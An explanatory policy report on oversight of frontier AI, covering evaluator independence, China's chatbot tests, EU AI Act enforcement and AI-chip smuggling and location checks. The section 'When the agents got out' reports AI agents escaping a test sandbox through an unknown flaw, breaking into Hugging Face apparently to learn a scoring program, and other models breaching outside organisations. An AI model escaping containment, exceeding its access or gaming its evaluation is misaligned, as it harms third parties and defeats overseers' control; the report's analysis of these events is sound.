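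Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, but the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review. Goodfire may have a similar conflict, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

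Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company for access, which gives them a reason to soften their findings. An AI developer that dislikes a report can offer the evaluator less access next time, at least until Illinois' audits begin, whereas a listed company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the change and find another. METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that METR resisted this pressure in that case, though a less prominent group might find that harder.

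AI auditors mostly check a company against a safety framework that the company wrote itself, whereas financial auditors use standards that the client didn't write. An auditor also risks less by approving a dangerous model than by approving false accounts. The terms Transluce published for its OpenAI pilot, for example, include nothing about liability.

Anthropic chose METR and set the limits of its access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic prefers to compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and banks can't choose them or decide what they may see.

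### China's tests before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching it to the Chinese public. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party, and officials can run their own tests before accepting the filing.

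A technical standard from February 2024 defines 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of business secrets and invasion of privacy. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. Reviewers then put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, made up of harmless questions, many of which touch on Chinese politics, culture and history. This last test stops a company from passing with a model that won't discuss anything sensitive.

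These tests check what a chatbot says, and very little of what they check concerns severe risks. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which is far too lenient for instructions on making a biological weapon. The standard tells companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for cyberattacks or weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The filing rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a developer could run a highly capable model internally without filing anything.

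## Investigations and penalties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the developer. California and New York rely on their attorneys general, who must go to court to obtain much smaller penalties.

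### How an EU case proceeds

Five articles of the EU's AI Act set out most of the procedure: *Article 90* on alerts, *Article 91* on information requests, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules on access to models and on the company's defence.

| Step | Trigger | What the Commission can do | What the company can do |
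|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | It needs the information to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Ask for more time, giving reasons |
| Evaluation | The answers are insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk | Demand access to the model | Object to an outside expert's appointment |
| Corrective measures | It considers them necessary and appropriate | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
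| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | See the evidence, reply in writing and go to court |

The Commission doesn't have to take every step. It could fine a company for a misleading answer, for example, without ever testing its model.

A case can start with a complaint. Companies that build products on another developer's model can report that developer to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must identify themselves and give reasons. People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. For example, an engineer who knows that a company understated a model's training compute could use this tool if the model is on the EU market. The general public also has a complaint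 tool, but the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as covering AI systems, such as chatbots, that the Office supervises.

The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means at least 31 experts if every seat is filled.

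The Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue before it sends an information request, but it doesn't have to. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

If the answers aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand much more access than outside evaluators usually get. It can ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and every level of access the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run and then train the model to pass them.

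Finding independent evaluators may be harder. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the groups with the most experience testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with the companies they would be evaluating. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

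These powers cover only documents and models. Mondaq notes that for some AI systems the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people, but the articles on models give it no such power. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell systems built on their own models, so the Office might be able to visit them.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require safeguards if it has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. In urgent cases, it can issue an order before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Such an order can keep a model off the market altogether.

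Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

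### The first requests

The AI Office used these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and would have dealt with the requests directly. The later date was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the AI Act on LinkedIn that weekend. Her post may explain the discrepancy.

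Sources also leave some doubt about whether companies had to answer, but on the Act's wording the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it replies misleadingly. The Act does not distinguish between simple and binding requests for general-purpose models. Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

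One set of requests dealt with safety and security, including how companies use outside evaluators and monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Boursorama, however, gives more than 30 as the total number of companies for both sets. Some companies probably received both kinds of request, since Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. MLex reports that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia.

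The Commission didn't name any recipients at first, but later confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In early November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing the answers. She described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act itself requires developers to evaluate their models, while the Code of Practice calls for outside testers, with exceptions. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that its own tests are good enough.

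### The people who enforce the rules

Just before enforcement began, a Commission official said the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models.

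The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers eleven weeks to answer essentially one question about one company. This suggests that a safety team of 38 could do about 15 studies of that size at once, if it did nothing else. That is enough to examine the leading developers closely, but not to examine all the companies with systemic-risk models as well as the 30 or more with missing summaries.

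The Office can call on outside experts. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, and the scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. These experts can help design tests and interpret the results, but the Office's staff have to run the cases.

### When the agents got out

The incidents of summer 2026 gave the Office an early test. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

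Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Some of those tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Officials said both companies told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI probably did so quickly, since it went public the same week it discovered that its agents were responsible (20 July, according to its incident report). Anthropic may have notified the Commission more than three months after the first break-in. That isn't necessarily a breach of the Code of Practice, because the company may not have known at first that its models were involved.

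A regulator that relies on incident reports therefore also relies on how well developers monitor their own agents. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture, partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In October, she had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

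### Does EU law cover a model that isn't on sale?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, so it doesn't apply to a break-out during testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

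An obvious weakness in the official's argument is that the EU duties normally start when a company decides to sell a model, and a company that loses control of one hasn't offered it to anyone. The Commission would presumably also have to cite effects on Hugging Face's European users, because the company is American.

The Commission has a stronger case when a model reaches the market. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and a test that went wrong could be evidence that it had not done so. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything after the start of a model's first large training run as one lifecycle, which would make a developer's conduct during testing relevant once it releases the model.

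Neither argument helps with a model that a developer never releases. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the three models that Anthropic disclosed was internal. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own research, and EU law would then be least certain for that model. California's law covers internal use, but it defines a reportable incident so narrowly that if an unreleased model hacked a company without hurting anyone, the incident could fall outside both laws.

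A company could also argue that it shouldn't be fined over the July break-ins because they happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines. However, the duties for newly released models had applied since August 2025, and the five-year limit would let the Commission look back as far as the break-ins.

So far, the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It talked to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, sent its first information requests in August and consulted its scientific panel on 9 October. On 6 November, it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had called the process an investigation in October, but Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and described a formal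 investigation only as a possible next step.

### Enforcement in the United States

No American regulator has comparable powers over AI models. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue large developers for civil penalties, but it doesn't authorize the state to test a model or take it off the market. The Attorney General's office has neither confirmed nor denied that it is investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI allegedly released in breach of its own safety framework. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were already investigating the escaped agents, but she didn't name the states.

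New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, the state's attorney general would have to rely on older laws, such as those against deceiving consumers. After that, the new office in the Department of Financial Services should give New York more specialist staff than California has under SB 53.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can investigate developers anywhere in the country. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which state officials may find difficult to get by themselves. But its general authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, not AI safety as such. It could act against a developer that lied to customers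 about its safeguards, but it would have a harder case against one that was honest about weak ones. It also normally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

The table compares the maximum penalties for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover. Governor Hochul's office gave the New York figures when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For this company | Share of turnover |
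|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million | 3% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million to $3 million per violation | 0.005% to 0.015% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |

California would have to prove 600 violations to match the EU's maximum fine. The attorney general could count each missing document or unreported incident as a separate violation, but reaching hundreds would take an extraordinary case. At recent rental prices, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would pay for less than a day of a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations. The EU's maximum would cover more than half the cost of a run ten times as large.

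These figures overstate the EU's practical advantage, because a fine has to be proportionate to the breach and the Commission must take into account a company's commitments under the Code. Even so, the power to restrict sales may worry a large developer more than a fine. If a quarter of this company's turnover came from the EU and all of it depended on one model, two months off the market would cost about $830 million in sales.

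The systems differ most for small companies. The EU's €15 million alternative applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of a year's turnover. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model before it had many customers would face no civil penalty under that law.

### Fines early, or dialogue first?

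In a letter sent before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible disaster.

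The Commission said it would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and it has good reasons to do so. Developers know far more about their models than the Office does, and a company that expects a fine for every incident may look less hard for incidents or argue that they don't count. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before the public knew, and the Commission would want them to keep reporting incidents early. If it issued its first fine over an unreleased model and lost in court, it would also weaken its position in later cases.

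The US government might retaliate, too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The risk of retaliation has no bearing on whether a developer broke the rules, but the Commission can't ignore it because most of the leading developers are American.

The AI Office had already tried dialogue, however, and this had mainly given larger providers more time. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. In August, a year after the duty to publish a summary began for new models, more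 than 30 companies still hadn't published one or joined the informal talks.

The case for early fines is strongest for these missing summaries, because the Commission can see whether a summary exists and companies have had a year to write one. But such fines would do little to reduce severe risks. Asking more questions about the break-ins makes sense while the facts and the law are uncertain, as long as the Commission enforces the deadlines for answering. An incomplete answer from OpenAI or Anthropic to the November questions would itself be a breach. The Commission could probably fine the company for it without first settling whether the Act covers a model in testing.

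## Checking where the chips are

The EU's AI Office knows which developers to contact, but the Bureau of Industry and Security often doesn't know who has the chips it restricts, because a chip can change hands several times after the original exporter has filed its paperwork. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau has "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after their first export.

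### How many chips reach China illegally

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 466,000 actual chips, because about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is faster than the H100.

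Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate how many chips have been smuggled. One starts with cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, as described in indictments and press investigations. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its middle assumption is that investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, which means multiplying by four, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

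The other calculation starts with dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal and reporters can find the sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. The dealer calculation borrows much of its method from CNAS, so the two groups' similar figures for 2024 confirm each other less than they appear to. Two cases that no court has decided, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases.

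Trade records are a useful check because they don't depend on those allegations. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion would fit with smugglers hiding the shipments from Malaysian customs but having no reason to hide them from Chinese customs. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains restricted chips.

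Nobody has a comparable estimate for 2026 yet. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives 276,000 chips for the year, a figure the Institute for Progress assumed in a scenario, equal to 4% of US chipmakers' planned production.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, over servers that a Southeast Asian company had bought. Prosecutors trace at least $510 million worth of shipments to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so the total could be well above $510 million. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the total. Many reports describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case, but Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto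 desvío de servidores a China* points out that $2.5 billion is what the company allegedly spent on servers in 2024 and 2025.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that said it was building AI infrastructure in Thailand. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed. That figure fits Epoch AI's estimate of about 80,000 chips, since 10,000 eight-chip servers at 10.2 kilowatts each would draw 102 megawatts. Nvidia replied that start-ups can use the servers to help raise money for data-centre space. That may be true of some, but the seller could still have asked where the servers would be kept in the meantime.

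The case against Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, is less certain. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, been in storage or been on their way to a data centre. At the low end, Epoch AI assumes that none of them reached China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports allegations that some Megaspeed servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai, and says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June.

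Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, who allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers about who would use them. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade and procurement records for restricted chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the group traced $13.4 million worth through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so its total could leave out a much larger trade.

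### Registers, declarations and inspections

The simplest checks compare what companies say they have with what is actually there.

| Check | What it can show | How a smuggler can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers | Who should have each chip, and where | Move the label to another machine |
| Buyer's declaration | What the buyer is willing to sign | Lie, or sign through a shell company |
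| Site inspection | Which machines are there that day | Dummy servers, or a corrupt inspector |
| Location signal | That a working chip is within a certain distance | Copy the chip's secret key, or disconnect the chip and blame a fault |

CNAS (2025) proposed that companies notify the Bureau whenever they export a controlled chip, re-export it or sell it to a new owner, which would let the Bureau build a register. The November 2026 rule takes a partial step in that direction by requiring monthly reports for some shipments to five countries. But the reports don't list serial numbers, so an official couldn't use them to tell whether a particular machine in Kuala Lumpur is the one the exporter sent.

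Nvidia already requires buyers of its most advanced servers to certify where and how they use them, and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that the inspections are often left to local sales staff from Nvidia or Supermicro, who have an incentive to keep customers buying. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

The Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by using a hair dryer to peel serial-number labels off real servers and sticking them on dummies. According to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee, a December 2024 investigation by The Information had already found that smugglers duplicated serial numbers when they heard that an inspection was coming. A register would not have caught them, because the inspector would have found every number listed in it.

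The US government has very few inspectors of its own. At a House hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the Bureau had "only 11 export control officers" checking overseas how buyers use controlled goods, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Their work also covers many products other than AI chips. David Peters, who heads export enforcement, said more money would pay for more officers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau received about $191 million in funding and collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution.

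Even so, inspectors can check a random sample of machines instead of every one. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites would fill about 10,750 eight-chip servers. If 5% of the servers on a list that size were missing, an inspector who asked to see 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If more than a third were missing, as the figures for Megaspeed's imports could imply, seven would be enough.

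Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the operator can't guess the sample in advance and the inspector can recognise a fake. The inspector would meet both conditions by choosing the servers on the day, switching them on and checking each chip's digital signature. A dummy with a genuine label still can't produce a genuine chip's signature.

Remote video checks cost less, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), warns that an operator can stage them or fake the video with AI. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. A hidden tracker can follow a server in a container while the server is off, which most other methods can't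 do. But it is a tool for investigating suspects, and smugglers who know about it can search the boxes.

### How a chip can show where it is

Most proposals for locating a chip measure how long it takes to respond to a message, a method that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out in 2024. Satellite positioning is less reliable because the signals are weak inside a data centre and fairly easy to fake.

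A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in a protected part of its hardware and sends the result back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chipmaker's records. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and only a device with that chip's key can produce the signature.

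The server then turns the delay into a distance. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

**greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious regulator would use the higher figure, since radio links are almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

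Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip to a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A correctly signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Routing the traffic through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help a smuggler, because the random number still has to travel to the chip and back.

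The same reply doesn't show where in the region the chip is, because the delay limits the chip's distance from the server but doesn't give its direction. The chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore or parts of Indonesia. Using several landmark servers narrows the area to places within every server's limit. But the limits are usually well above the true distance, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A 40-millisecond reply could come from China or from a badly connected data centre near Kuala Lumpur.

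Measuring delay is much less useful close to a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark server there could rule out a chip on the Chinese side only if the reply arrived within about one millisecond. An ordinary connection might take longer than that even to a data centre in the same city. This limitation matters in practice because C4ADS identified Vietnam as one of the transit countries.

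### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler can't make a chip in China reply faster to a landmark server, but can disconnect it from the internet and still use it to train models in a closed cluster. The server then gets no reply, as it would if the chip were broken, in a warehouse or waiting to be installed. IAPS notes that the method provides little information during shipping and storage, when many chips are diverted. It suggests using delay checks to find anomalies and then sending someone to inspect the chips.

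*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by the Georgetown University research group CSET, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares location methods for accuracy, security and ease of checking and repeating them. It favours a central system of delay checks backed by physical inspections, which it expects to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

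CSET wants one organisation to keep track of each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands. Otherwise, a first owner could sell a server and the second could claim it had no duty to report. CSET recommends that an outside operator certified by the Bureau run the landmark servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in looking for evidence that its own sales staff had missed something.

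The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then use the key on an ordinary computer in Malaysia to send quick, correctly signed replies while the real chip was being used in China. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

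Extracting keys is harder than moving stickers with a hair dryer, and if every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one. Scott Best, a security specialist at the chip-technology company Rambus, told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that the problem of trusting the replies is "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". Only a serious trial could show whether a system would withstand well-funded smugglers.

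### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this work. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, is an optional service to help data centres look after their chips. According to a May 2026 technical post by Nvidia, a small program on each server records power use, temperature, errors, how busy the chips are and the state of their connections, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud. The program can't change the server's settings, and anyone can inspect its source code.

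The service works out a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, says this is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That may be enough to identify the country in many cases, but it isn't clear how well the system works when an owner tries to fake the chip's location.

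Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Attestation is available for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but can't attest them. Epoch AI thinks Hoppers made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

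Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That would be less than 1% of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 if they were all H100s, or about 2% if they were all Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Both shares are lower now because Nvidia has sold many more chips this year. The 100,000 monitored chips are also less than a quarter of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

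*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds based outside the US would have to use the service. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) explains that customers can use it to show the Bureau the identity and location of their chips during an audit. Nvidia said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

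Nvidia's announcement gave neither a timetable nor a precise method for checking locations during audits (TecnoAndroid, 2026), and it disclosed no penalties (TechRadar, *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*). The owner installs the software and can presumably remove it. Nvidia can't switch off a chip that turns up in China (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*).

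The requirement could still have helped in a case like OBON's, because a company that claims to run 10,000 servers in Thailand would have to explain why none had ever reported from there. But the seller would have to notice the missing reports and stop shipping, and a buyer might avoid the requirement by calling itself something other than a cloud provider.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these voluntary checks mandatory. It would cover AI chips and computers in the two main export categories, 3A090 and 4A090. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the Senate then added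 a companion version to its annual defence bill.

Pressure to pass the act increased after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed employee. Congressional leaders have kept the act in the final defence package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at as much as 65%.

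*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the act, which requires a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware or software, or a periodic on-site audit or inventory. The Commerce Department would choose, so it could satisfy the act without requiring any chip to report its location. This is weaker than what Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, described when she said the three chip bills would mean that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as Eastland reported.

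Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced. The Supermicro case suggests this is a serious weakness, because the defendants allegedly used advance notice of inspections to prepare dummy equipment. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise inspections in its rules.

She also criticises the timetable. The department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement, so the deadline would fall in late 2027 if the president signs the defence bill this month. Chips already abroad would apparently be exempt until their owners moved or sold them. The requirement would take effect sooner if the department acted before the deadline, and CSET argues for some delay anyway, with companies choosing their own methods at first and the Bureau imposing one only after a testing period.

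The act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, which could be valuable even without new technology. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, it found tens of thousands fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The requirement would make it harder for a chipmaker to keep such a discrepancy to itself.

### Is tracking feasible, and is it safe?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's technical staff had said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

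Foster wants the act to pass, he has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. But two and a half weeks later, Nvidia told foreign neoclouds to install software that estimates a chip's location, so it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. A much better objection is that they are untested. Fleet Intelligence has mostly monitored chips for owners who wanted the service, which is very different from finding chips for a regulator when the owner is trying to hide them.

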